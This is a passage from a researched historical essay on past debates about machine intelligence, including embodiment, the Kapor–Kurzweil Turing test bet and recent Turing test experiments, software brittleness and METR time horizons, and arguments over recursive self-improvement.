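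"No, no, a thousand times no!!!" Fehlinger wrote two days later, because symbols against networks wasn't the point. He found Yudkowsky's stack of layers "too static", and quoted several pages of McCrone to show what he meant. A piece of information in a computer stays in one place and doesn't change, whereas in a brain it develops. A neuron settles into a state only after the rest of the brain has had time to respond, so its activity reflects the rest of the brain as much as the original stimulus. Fehlinger said this was not mysticism, and allowed that some "honkin' big" computer, without an "Intel inside" sticker, might simulate it all one day.

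He did not deny that machines could think, but he argued that a program simulating a brain would describe neurons and synapses, so an AI that read its own program would learn almost nothing about its ideas.

Yudkowsky did not take up this point. His second reply was mostly about the "Physicist's Paradigm", his name for the belief that one major trick must explain the mind. He thought that people on both sides based enormous claims on the tiny parts of the mind they knew about. He objected to the word "static" because his design had four layers that each behaved differently. He wrote that this might not be chaos, "but it ain't exactly crystalline either". Fehlinger had also warned him against his burning desire for a rocket fuel to power the Singularity. Yudkowsky answered that because he cared so much about the outcome, he didn't need to be attached to any particular theory of how to reach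 it.

They also disagreed about emotion. Fehlinger thought a passage promising a mind free of human failings was out of step with what neuroscientists were finding. Yudkowsky agreed that a human without emotions is stupid, but said an AI could use reasoning to get the abilities humans get from emotions. On 18 April he returned to the subject, delighted that he could "finally, FINALLY" answer it, and posted ten links to his new writing on Friendly AI.

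Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic, sided with Fehlinger and said the post had clarified a problem he had long felt with Yudkowsky's outlines. In his doctoral dissertation, about twelve years earlier, Broderick had favoured models of the mind based on Hopfield networks. In these neural networks, simple connected units all influence one another until the network settles into a stable pattern, so part of a memory can bring back the rest. When Yudkowsky asked him to be more specific, Broderick said he could only be more general and sent a link to some lecture notes.

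Yudkowsky knew about Hopfield networks and thought them fine for simple problems, but he did not believe they had the structure to picture his triangular light bulb. Anders Sandberg, who built models of memory for a living, agreed that a single Hopfield network was "rather boring" and said the interesting things happened when you connected several of them to one another and to other kinds of networks. He did not think it was impossible for a network to imagine a triangular light bulb, although getting it to bind the features together would be complicated. Nobody followed up on this remark, which was the most useful technical one in the thread.

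### Learning by being told

Hal Finney made the best case against Fehlinger. He doubted that every exchange of words relies on a lifetime of shared experience, since greetings and most questions and answers don't. He also pointed out that a newborn colt runs with the herd within hours, with almost no experience, because evolution has already organised its brain. Finney thought the same was mostly true of humans.

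He accepted that a machine would have to learn about the world before it could talk to people, and that Cyc seemed to have failed at this. But he did not think the machine had to "smell and taste and dance". People trapped in paralysed bodies have still acquired full language. He took this as proof that one can learn enough about the world "by being told".

Fehlinger answered, "By being told? No." He thought embodiment was probably necessary for intelligence. He cited Genie, an American girl whose family kept her isolated until she was thirteen, as an example of what happens to language without ordinary experience. He also cited the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who had argued that two manuals for translating an unknown language could each fit everything its speakers say and still contradict each other. Similar bodies and histories give people some assurance that they mean the same things,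 and Fehlinger did not see what would give us that assurance with an AI.

Finney's example proves less than he thought, because most paralysed people can see and hear, and all of them have a human brain. But Fehlinger weakened his own argument when he explained the colt by widening "experience" to include everything a species has accumulated in its genes. If an animal can inherit experience it never had, a mind can use experience without having lived through it. The question then becomes how to get other creatures' experience into a machine.

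### The bet

A year later Mitchell Kapor bet money on a similar argument. Kapor, who had founded Lotus, the company behind the best-selling spreadsheet of the 1980s, bet Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The wager was the first on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

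Kapor's reasons were close to Fehlinger's. He argued that people have bodies, and that their perceptions and emotions shape what they can think. They learn mainly from experience, and most of that knowledge is tacit, so nobody writes it down. A computer that had read a whole library would still lack it, and a judge would notice. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil mainly answered that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain and that programs based on their findings would think as people do. He also expected machines to have bodies, virtual ones if necessary.

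The bet is much stricter than the usual Turing test. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation. The computer has to meet two conditions:

1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three humans.

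For example, if the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 3, its median rank is 3, and it passes the second condition only if at least two of the humans have median ranks of 3 or lower.

The rules do not require candidates to tell the truth, and they may answer with fictional histories. This matters a good deal for the argument about embodiment, because a machine that never had a childhood only needs to invent one that holds up under two hours of questions. Another rule, which now seems strange, requires the judges and the human candidates to be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer.

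As of December 2026, neither man has won the bet. In 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript to show why. He expected a long period of dubious claims. Barnett (2020) asked who will win the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 525 forecasters have put Kurzweil's chance at 85%.

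### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

Nobody has published a trial under the rules of the bet, but several groups have run shorter ones. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each judge chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. They tested undergraduates and an online sample. They told two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

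Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, so they found it more convincing than the actual people. They picked LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%. The instructions made a large difference. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fell to 36% and 38% when they weren't told to adopt a persona. Bergen's explanation was that the models could appear human but were perhaps less good at working out how to do so.

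The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), reports that three systems did at least as well as chance. The third was GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 when the researchers repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result. They thought five minutes was too short and that nobody had followed Turing's instructions properly, so they put the players in separate rooms and set no time limit. They also ran the game Turing started from, in which a man pretends to be a woman. Judges were right in 16 of 37 of those games, no better than chance. Against GPT-4-Turbo they were right in 36 of 37.

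Time is probably not the explanation, since game length had no significant effect in this experiment on whether the judge was right. The model was already old, and the researchers had told it to answer formally, in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes, which is not how most students chat.

A Finnish experiment gives a better idea of what a newer model can do in a longer game. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a small language whose spoken form differs greatly from the written one. They described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it, so Bergen's doubt about whether models know what it takes to seem human soon stopped applying. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the machine, 16 got it wrong and 3 could not decide.

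| Experiment | System | Length of game | Judges who spotted the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 44% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 44% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit, average 14 minutes | 97% |
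| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | 47% |

The Finnish judges relied heavily on slang. In 23 exchanges they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and they were right twice. If Kapor was right, they should have done better when they looked for signs of a human life, and to a small extent they did. In 73 exchanges they went by signs of a personal self, such as memories, emotions and tastes, and they were right somewhat more often than wrong. Signs of a body and senses, such as what a respondent could see or feel at that moment, neither helped nor hurt, but the judges used them in only 14 exchanges. An earlier test among rock climbers had found some support for Kapor's view. In that test, a model got the slang and the facts of climbing right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

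The Finnish judges asked only about five questions each, although a game could last up to 100 minutes, close to Kapor's two hours. A determined judge with two hours could ask many more and have time to check the answers for contradictions.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Robert French had argued that such a judge would always win. In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, he held that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a human could pass even a typed test, because clever questions can bring out associations that people pick up by living in human bodies. He took this as a reason to give up the test, since a machine could be intelligent without being a copy of us. He later revised his opinion after very large collections of data became available.

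Freeman's idea that a person brings a whole life to each moment suggests an even harder test, in which the machine has to pass as somebody the judge knows. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) gave a language model ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it impersonate the researcher to friends and colleagues. The friends picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. When the model competed with another friend who was also impersonating the researcher, judges preferred the model in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also banned the obvious questions about shared memories, and players instead had to discuss problems such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper.

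### Experience at second hand

Fehlinger's doubt about a purely linguistic AI has not held up. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on text alone, yet the model can hold a conversation that strangers can't tell from a person's. Models of this kind can also write programs and solve maths problems, so they are doing more than imitating small talk.

His argument holds for a single sentence, which tells you very little by itself. But trillions of words contain a great deal about how the things they describe relate to one another. Someone who has never touched ice can learn from enough written accounts that it is slippery, that people shuffle across it with their arms out, and that they still fall and hurt their wrists. Kapor made the same mistake about tacit knowledge. No one person writes much of it down, but a billion people reveal a lot of it while writing about other things. Learning from books, which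 Kapor said would fail, worked long before anyone had reverse-engineered a brain, which was Kurzweil's plan.

Yudkowsky was also wrong when he told Fehlinger that a mind could not construct a thought without a sensory workspace. They argued for a week about symbols and dynamics, and both assumed that the senses, real or simulated, had to come first. Finney, who thought a machine could learn about the world by being told, was closer to the truth than either. Yudkowsky did write in his document that a seed AI might absorb some of humanity's knowledge by surfing the internet. Fehlinger quoted the line as an example of confusion and added, in disbelief, "**knowledge** from surfing the 'Net?"

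Yudkowsky's distrust of neural networks looks even worse. He said that people who really understood a problem wouldn't use one. Nobody did understand the problem, but neural networks solved it anyway. Sandberg's guess about connecting networks into larger structures was right, and image generators now draw triangular light bulbs on request. But Yudkowsky's other complaint, that networks are very hard to understand, debug or sensibly modify, is as valid as it was in 2001.

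Fehlinger's picture of how a mind works has proved more accurate than his forecast. Freeman had complained that cognitive scientists thought it impossible to throw everything you have into the computation every time. LLaMa comes very close to doing this, using nearly all of its 405 billion learned numbers to produce each piece of a word, though many newer models use only some of theirs. In LLaMa, a word sets off a pattern of activity that depends on the rest of the conversation and on everything the model has learned, not on a stored list of definitions. This is similar to what Edelman said about the Chinese character.

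The claim that a mind needs a body now holds only in a weaker form. Language models have not had human experiences, but they learned from people who had, and it is hard to see how they could have learned what ice is like from writers who had never touched anything. Many current models also train on pictures and sound. We cannot learn from any of the Turing tests whether a model feels anything, and the authorities Fehlinger cited were writing about consciousness at least as much as about intelligence.

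His question about source code is the part that lasted. A language model's source code is short and consists mostly of instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers. Even with the best imaginable codic cortex, an AI reading that code would find nothing about ice or hotdogs, because all of that is in the learned numbers, which no programmer wrote. An AI can still copy those numbers exactly, measure them and experiment on them, which no human can do with a brain, and it can write a better program for training the next model. But it cannot read its own thoughts as code, as Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to.

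## Would faster computers help if software stayed unreliable?

Leitl and Fehlinger objected to particular ideas about how to build a mind. Many working programmers had a more ordinary reason for doubt, the poor quality of the software they used. Chips became about twice as fast every year or two, yet programs still crashed, and new versions often felt slower than old ones. If the industry couldn't produce a reliable word processor, faster chips seemed unlikely to help anyone produce a superintelligence.

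Jaron Lanier gave this complaint its best-known form in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay for Edge in September 2000 (Lanier, 2000). He attacked six beliefs that he grouped together as "cybernetic totalism". The last was that computers would soon become masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020, which he regarded as a doctrine about the end of the world. Much of the essay is about philosophy and culture, but Lanier asked readers to judge separately his claim that believers had confused the ideal computers of theory with the ones people actually own.

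### The "Great Shame" of computer science

Lanier did not dispute the hardware forecasts. He took Moore's Law to mean that the computing speed a given sum of money buys doubles about every year and a half. Thirty years allow twenty doublings, which multiply speed by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Lanier therefore thought that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. He admitted that nobody could yet test what such a machine could do.

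He called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers didn't write much better software as computers got much faster. He saw a reverse Moore's Law, in which programs became slower and more bloated until they used up all the new hardware's capacity. He conceded that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved and people had learned to run larger databases.

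He illustrated the problem with his own laptops. Around 1990, a program that indexed his files so he could search them by content took about an hour to run. Ten years later, on a much faster laptop with much more storage, he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

Part of the reason is that the work often grows faster than the data. A program that compares every file with every other file needs about half a million comparisons for a thousand files and about two million for two thousand, so someone who doubles both the number of files and the speed of the computer will wait twice as long. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data to and from disks, which delayed the transfer of data.

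Lanier's laptop is a weaker example than it looks. Laptop disks grew several hundredfold during the 1990s, so Lanier had far more to index, and a program that took ten times as long was probably handling each file a good deal faster than before.

Lanier's complaint about brittleness was better. "Software breaks before it bends," he wrote. A bridge with one loose bolt stays up, but one wrong character can stop a program from running. This makes old programs risky to change, so companies keep them and build new code around them. As the system grows, more effort goes into fixing mismatches between pieces that different people wrote for different purposes. Programmers could plan ahead to make the work easier for later programmers, but planning is slow and expensive, and Lanier thought Moore's Law made this worse by pushing companies to rush out new releases.

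Lanier then asked whether people were bad at writing software or whether the problem was intrinsic to software, in which case a superhuman programmer would face it too. He had only what he called metaphorical support for the second possibility. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer can write a small web program quickly, but it won't look very different from other quickly written ones. In every example he knew, anything that could change fast couldn't change much. He was therefore unimpressed by colleagues who imagined that a neural network running on Linux would eventually become so large and fast, through Moore's Law, that it would have a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system.

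Lanier expected superb hardware running mediocre software to need more and more maintenance, until almost everyone alive was looking after it. He called this "a planet of helpdesks". He joked that if superintelligent robots set out to destroy us, a Windows crash would probably save us, and the robots would beg us to reboot them. More seriously, he described bad software as the best insurance humanity had.

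The joke works only if an unreliable machine is also incapable, a claim Lanier never argued for. People are unreliable too, but they were still able to build computers.

### Spiritual robots at Stanford

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had raised a similar doubt that spring, on a symposium panel with Kurzweil. Holland had invented genetic algorithms, a form of the evolutionary method that Leitl favoured, so he was not hostile to unusual ways of making software. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised the symposium, which took place on 1 April 2000. Zero Powers (2000) passed the announcement on to the Extropians list in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?* So many people came that some had to watch by video from a second room. In *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, a Slashdot contributor, csy, enjoyed the irony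 that the microphones failed and the lights kept dimming.

Holland told the audience that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law". He expected intelligent machines eventually, but not by 2100. He used Go, a board game with vastly more possible positions than chess, to show how little speed alone can achieve.

A Go board has 19 lines in each direction, and each of the 361 points where they cross is empty, black or white. One more line in each direction adds 39 points, which multiplies the number of arrangements by 3³⁹, or about four billion billion. A computer that had to examine every arrangement would need to double in speed about 62 times to finish the larger board in the same time. At Lanier's rate of one doubling every year and a half, that would take about 93 years.

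Holland concluded that people needed better theory more than faster chips. He said predictions thirty years ahead had always been wrong unless a strong theory supported them. Mike Linksvayer, a member of the Extropians list who attended, reported in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000) that Holland also compared machine intelligence to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades without getting very far.

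Kurzweil claimed that something like Moore's Law applied to software too. The claim contradicted most people's intuitions, and Linksvayer was eager to hear the reasons for it, but when Holland asked, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Holland also asked Bill Joy, who had helped write a famous operating system, how much operating systems had progressed in thirty years. Joy replied that the function of an operating system is fixed.

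Someone asked whether people who knew how to create machine intelligence a century from now could run it on the computers of 2000. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec thought those computers were too slow and had too little storage. Linksvayer could understand the point about storage, but he wondered why an intelligent program couldn't just run very slowly. If it could, faster chips would mainly help people discover the right program.

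John Koza, a researcher who used computers to evolve inventions, described how much computation that discovery might take. He had found that evolving a program to imitate a tiny piece of human perception, equivalent to perhaps a second of brain activity, took about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary PC. Linksvayer pointed out that this was less discouraging than it sounded, because once one program has learned something, anybody can copy it. AI companies now rely on this when they spend months training a model on enormous numbers of chips and then run as many copies as they can afford.

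Slashdot readers were less respectful than the panel. One complained that some speakers were "millionaire/dilettantes" who had only recently taken up the subject. This reader wanted to hear from people in neural networks and machine learning, many of whom had chosen their careers because they thought Moore's Law might let them build intelligent machines within their lifetimes. Another reader had met a young man handing out business cards for a Singularity website. This reader's friend suggested that the site should say the Singularity had not happened yet and tell visitors to hit "Refresh".

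Others took the prediction more seriously. One reader summarised Kurzweil as believing that machines hundreds of times faster than a brain would learn more in a few years than humanity had in thousands. This summary leaves out what program the machines would run. Another pointed out that human brains are physical objects, so anyone who thinks intelligent machines are impossible must explain why people couldn't build a device with the same properties. That is a good answer to someone who claims such machines are impossible, but Holland had not claimed that. The reader who wanted to hear from the neural-network researchers turned out to have the best idea.

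### Kurzweil's answer

Kurzweil (2001) replied to Lanier the following summer in *One Half of an Argument*. He diagnosed Lanier with "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he credited to a colleague, Lucas Hendrich. He argued that engineers who struggle every day with the details of a hard problem tend to underestimate how fast their whole field is moving.

He gave the example of biochemists in 1985 who doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years. They had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and at that pace the job would take ten thousand years. But if the amount they transcribed doubled every year, they would have about a tenth of the genome after ten years, when the project would still look hopeless, and 82% after thirteen. They would finish early in the fourteenth year.

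Kurzweil attributed this kind of doubling to accelerating returns, but he did not think any single technology could keep it up. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then very fast, then leveling off as it nears its limits. The approaching limit pushes people to find a replacement, which begins its own S-curve. For example, engineers could shrink vacuum tubes only so far, and then transistors took over. Kurzweil counted five such technologies in twentieth-century computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth.

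He admitted that software was improving more slowly than hardware. After forty years of writing software, he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every year. Twenty-five years earlier, a dozen or more people had needed at least a year for work that his teams of three or four now finished in a few months. This roughly fits his estimate, which implies an eighteenfold improvement over 25 years.

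But these figures support Lanier's argument more than Kurzweil seems to have noticed. Over thirty years, hardware that doubles every year improves by a factor of about a billion, while productivity that doubles every six years improves by a factor of 32. Even that gain in productivity brings programmers no closer to creating a mind if nobody knows what they should write.

Kurzweil's argument was stronger when he cited particular programs. In 1985, a $5,000 speech-recognition package had a vocabulary of a thousand words, needed three hours of training, could not handle continuous speech and made a lot of mistakes. By 2001, a $50 package had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and handled continuous speech much more accurately. He pointed to aircraft landing software as proof that complex programs need not be brittle, and said he knew of no crash it had caused. As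 for slow computers, he invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old one, and said people could have had instant responses if they had stopped asking for new features.

His evidence mixed several different kinds of progress:

| Kurzweil's evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Processor price-performance doubles about every year | Speed and cost |
| Software productivity doubles about every six years | The cost of programmers' work |
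| Speech package falls from $5,000 to $50 | Cost |
| Training time falls from three hours to five minutes | Users' time |
| Vocabulary rises from 1,000 to 100,000 words | Capability |
| Continuous speech and better accuracy | Capability, but with no figure for accuracy |
| Landing software with no known crashes | Reliability, but with no failure rate |
| Speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of brain scanning double every year | Speed and cost |

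The exponential trends are all in speed or cost. The evidence for improved capability is a comparison of two products, and Lanier had already granted that speech recognition was getting better.

### Copying the brain

Kurzweil's more important answer was that programmers could copy the software of intelligence from the brain instead of inventing it. He complained that Lanier had ignored this plan and had accused him of expecting the software to appear by magic.

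Kurzweil thought it realistic to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. When Watts attached his model to a speech-recognition system, the system could pick out one speaker against background sounds, which earlier systems could not do. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain's power by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030. He put the Singularity at perhaps 2040 or 2050, and objected that Lanier had attributed a much earlier date to him.

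Kurzweil also answered the fear that a program as complex as a mind would be hopelessly brittle. He estimated that the human genome, without its repetition, holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, which was less than Microsoft Word, and that the brain's wiring holds about a million times more than the genome. He took this as evidence that the brain's connections start out largely random and then organise themselves. He used self-organising methods, including neural networks, in his own pattern recognition work, and argued that they let a system become more complex without the brittleness of explicit rules.

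The comparison with Word is slightly misleading, because a genome can't build anything without a living cell to read it. But the principle was sound and is the best part of his reply. Lanier's examples of brittle software were all programs people had written line by line.

### "Grow up and do some real criticism"

Other replies to Lanier were shorter and ruder. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lanier had attacked by name in his manifesto, told him on Edge to "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to." Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, quoted the line to the Extropians list with some relish. He also mentioned that Dennett, in the same reply, had dismissed the futurists' hope of soon achieving physical immortality through cell repair as a foolish fantasy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after John Searle,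 a philosopher who argued that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. Neither remark is about whether software can keep up with hardware.

Leitl (2000) was more polite. In *Lanier's losing his edge?*, he pasted the manifesto into an email because Edge had split it across fourteen pages, and invited people to "deconstruct at leisure". He thought Lanier was "not stupid" and had made several points, but he disliked the general tone and had already noticed some non sequiturs. Leitl had a low opinion of hand-written software himself, so he had less to disagree with than most. *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, on a news site run by the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, was harsher. It includes the editor's admittedly uncharitable summary of the argument, "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded."

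Eric Raymond, a programmer known for championing open source, answered a later essay in which Lanier argued that brittle software would hold back any very rapid takeoff. In *Reply to Lanier* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Raymond disputed that living things are less brittle than programs. Lanier had written that small changes in genes lead smoothly to small changes in bodies. Raymond replied that nobody who had seen what a single mutation can do to a fruit fly would believe this. Changes in the genes that lay out a fly's body can give it legs where its antennae should be. He added that we rarely see the worst genetic failures in people because most of those affected die in the womb.

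Raymond also thought Lanier had mistaken the faults of Microsoft Windows for faults of software in general. He used Linux and had far less trouble than his neighbours who used Windows, and people with Macs had even less. He wrote that making software robust was difficult, but that it was an engineering problem.

This is one enthusiast's experience, and Linux crashes too. Still, if some systems are much more reliable than others on similar hardware, much of the trouble must come from how people write them. Raymond's argument from biology is more interesting. Nature does have brittle parts, and it compensates by producing a great many embryos and losing the ones that fail.

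### Measuring ability in hours

Kurzweil had no general measure of what software could do. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, proposed one called the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. A model with a four-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

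The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. METR has since reported that the abilities models need for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

An early-2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, described how METR had added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and arrived at a faster estimate of progress. The post estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year means doubling about every 3.6 months, while Kurzweil thought programmers' productivity took six years to double, twenty times as long. The two figures measure different things, but Holland's complaint that software lags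 behind Moore's Law is out of date. AI companies also use AI models in their own research, which METR has studied separately.

A time horizon measures capability, but Lanier was complaining about reliability. A model fails half the tasks at its horizon. Suppose a project needs five such tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, and nobody catches the mistakes. The project succeeds about 3% of the time. If someone can check the answer to a single task, and the model makes five independent attempts at it, at least one succeeds about 97% of the time. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the same unreliable program can be nearly useless or very useful depending on whether anyone can check its work.

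### What became of brittleness

Faster computers did help, in almost the way Lanier found ridiculous. Researchers ran neural networks on Linux machines, made the networks much larger as chips improved, and ended up with programs that can write and repair other programs. There was no single moment of insight, and people also had to invent better network designs and training methods. Lanier had allowed for such advances when he wrote that he saw no evidence Moore's Law could outrun the problems of software without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

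Holland was right that examining every position would never solve Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, after learning which moves looked promising and ignoring nearly all the others. But Holland also thought progress would have to wait for a strong theory of intelligence, and it came without one. Researchers still have no such theory. Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain region by region was also unnecessary, although he was right to expect that self-organising systems would be less brittle than lists of rules.

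Lanier had complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". A language model is statistical, and it can usually make sense of a misspelt or badly worded request that would have stopped an older program. But it may also carry on when it ought to stop. Older programs often crashed when something unexpected happened, so the user at least knew that something had gone wrong. A model may instead produce a fluent wrong answer, or code that runs but does the wrong thing.

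The older kind of brittleness remains. One wrong character can still break a program that an AI wrote, and companies still depend on decades-old code that they are afraid to change. But an AI can now read the error message, fix the character and run the program again, which is much of the work Lanier expected to occupy a planet of helpdesks.

Unreliable software is poor protection against powerful machines. Even in 2000, many systems had a watchdog timer, a simple device that restarts a computer when it stops responding, so engineers didn't always have to reboot a crashed machine by hand.

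## Would a self-improving program keep improving?

In his 1998 contribution to Hanson's discussion of the Singularity, the Extropian philosopher Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that drastic superintelligence would follow immediately.

Most doubters balked at human-level AI itself, and More knew it was unusual to object at a later step. He granted that faster chips would easily turn a human-level machine into one that thinks like a person, only faster. But speed alone can only do so much, and Vinge himself had remarked that a very fast-thinking dog still can't play chess. A sped-up human mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and a community of ordinary researchers can match some of its speed by dividing up the work.

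His best point was that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to use it to produce anything smarter. He saw no reason why AIs should do better without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. He thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", partly because he thought economies and institutions would slow everything down.

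The comparison with cognitive scientists is a little unfair, because a machine could presumably copy its own program, change one part and quickly test whether the copy worked better, which they could not do with a brain. The machine would still need a way to choose which changes to try.

### The engineer who gets 1% smarter

Hanson thought some believers pictured a single engineer working to make itself 1% smarter, then finding the next 1% a little sooner because it was smarter, and so on. He pointed out that the engineer's intelligence would become infinite within a finite time, but only if each 1% was no harder to find than the last.

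An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose the first 1% improvement takes a month and the task never gets harder. The second takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third takes even less, and the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 months, or just under eight and a half years. If each 1% improvement instead takes 2% more work than the one before, the engineer makes about seventy improvements in the same 101 months and ends up only about twice as intelligent as when it started.

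Hanson thought past experience fit the second case better. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers get faster with practice, but the improvement slows. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades, yet Moore's Law had not sped up, because chips got harder to design as engineers got better.

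The last example challenged one of Yudkowsky's own arguments. In an earlier essay, he had imagined computers as clever as people taking over the work of speeding up computers. The first doubling of speed takes them two years. Because they then work twice as fast, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, and computing power becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown over half a century, but doubling times did not seem to have shrunk in proportion. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument.

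Damien Sullivan added that the self-improvement loop already existed, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. So far it had produced exponential growth. He could imagine computers taking over more of the design work, but he saw no reason to expect explosive growth as a result.

### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Singularity Analysis* that More's objection was the best anyone had raised, because it was about AI and cognitive science and so could be answered. His notes for an answer grew until he realised they should be a separate document, which became *Coding a Transhuman AI*.

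His answer uses three quantities. Power is the amount of computing the AI has. Efficiency is how much intelligence its program gets out of that power. Intelligence is the result. A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code further, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again. Power stays roughly fixed in the short term and grows over months with Moore's Law. It rises sharply only when the AI is intelligent enough to design better circuits or help build nanotechnology.

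This loop stalls at a bottleneck if each gain in intelligence adds almost nothing to the AI's efficiency. It runs away past what Yudkowsky called the "Transcend Point", where each gain leads to another at least as large. A stuck AI might get through a bottleneck by searching ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, but he did not expect this to work if the problem lay deep in the AI's architecture.

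Suppose, for illustration, that the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points on some scale of intelligence, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain can never exceed 10/(1 − r) points.

| Total points gained | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 rounds | 17.5 | 27.1 | 33.1 |
| After 10 rounds | 20.0 | 65.1 | 159.4 |
| After 50 rounds | 20.0 | 99.5 | 11,639 |
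| Eventually | 20 | 100 | No limit |

More and Hanson in effect expected r to fall below 1, while Yudkowsky expected it to rise above 1 once the AI understood its own design. Nobody could measure r, because nobody had a program that could improve itself round after round. Even a few rounds would have revealed little about whether r was above or below 1. After three rounds, the AI that will stall at 100 points has 27 and the AI that will never stall has 33, and any real test of intelligence might miss that difference.

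In a real AI, r could also change from one round to the next, as Yudkowsky expected. A round might last an hour or ten years, so an r above 1 does not by itself produce a hard takeoff. And if r stayed at 0.9, the AI's total gain would still approach ten times the gain from its first round, which could take it well past every human without any explosion.

### A plateau at human level

Yudkowsky then gave a stronger version of More's argument than More had. He pointed out that nearly all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence. This may be a coincidence, but it may also mark a universal bottleneck, so human level is a reasonable guess for where AIs will get stuck. Yudkowsky's earlier "Algernon's Law" supplied some of the theory behind this argument. It held that evolution would already have made any simple change that greatly raised human intelligence, unless the change had a serious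 drawback.

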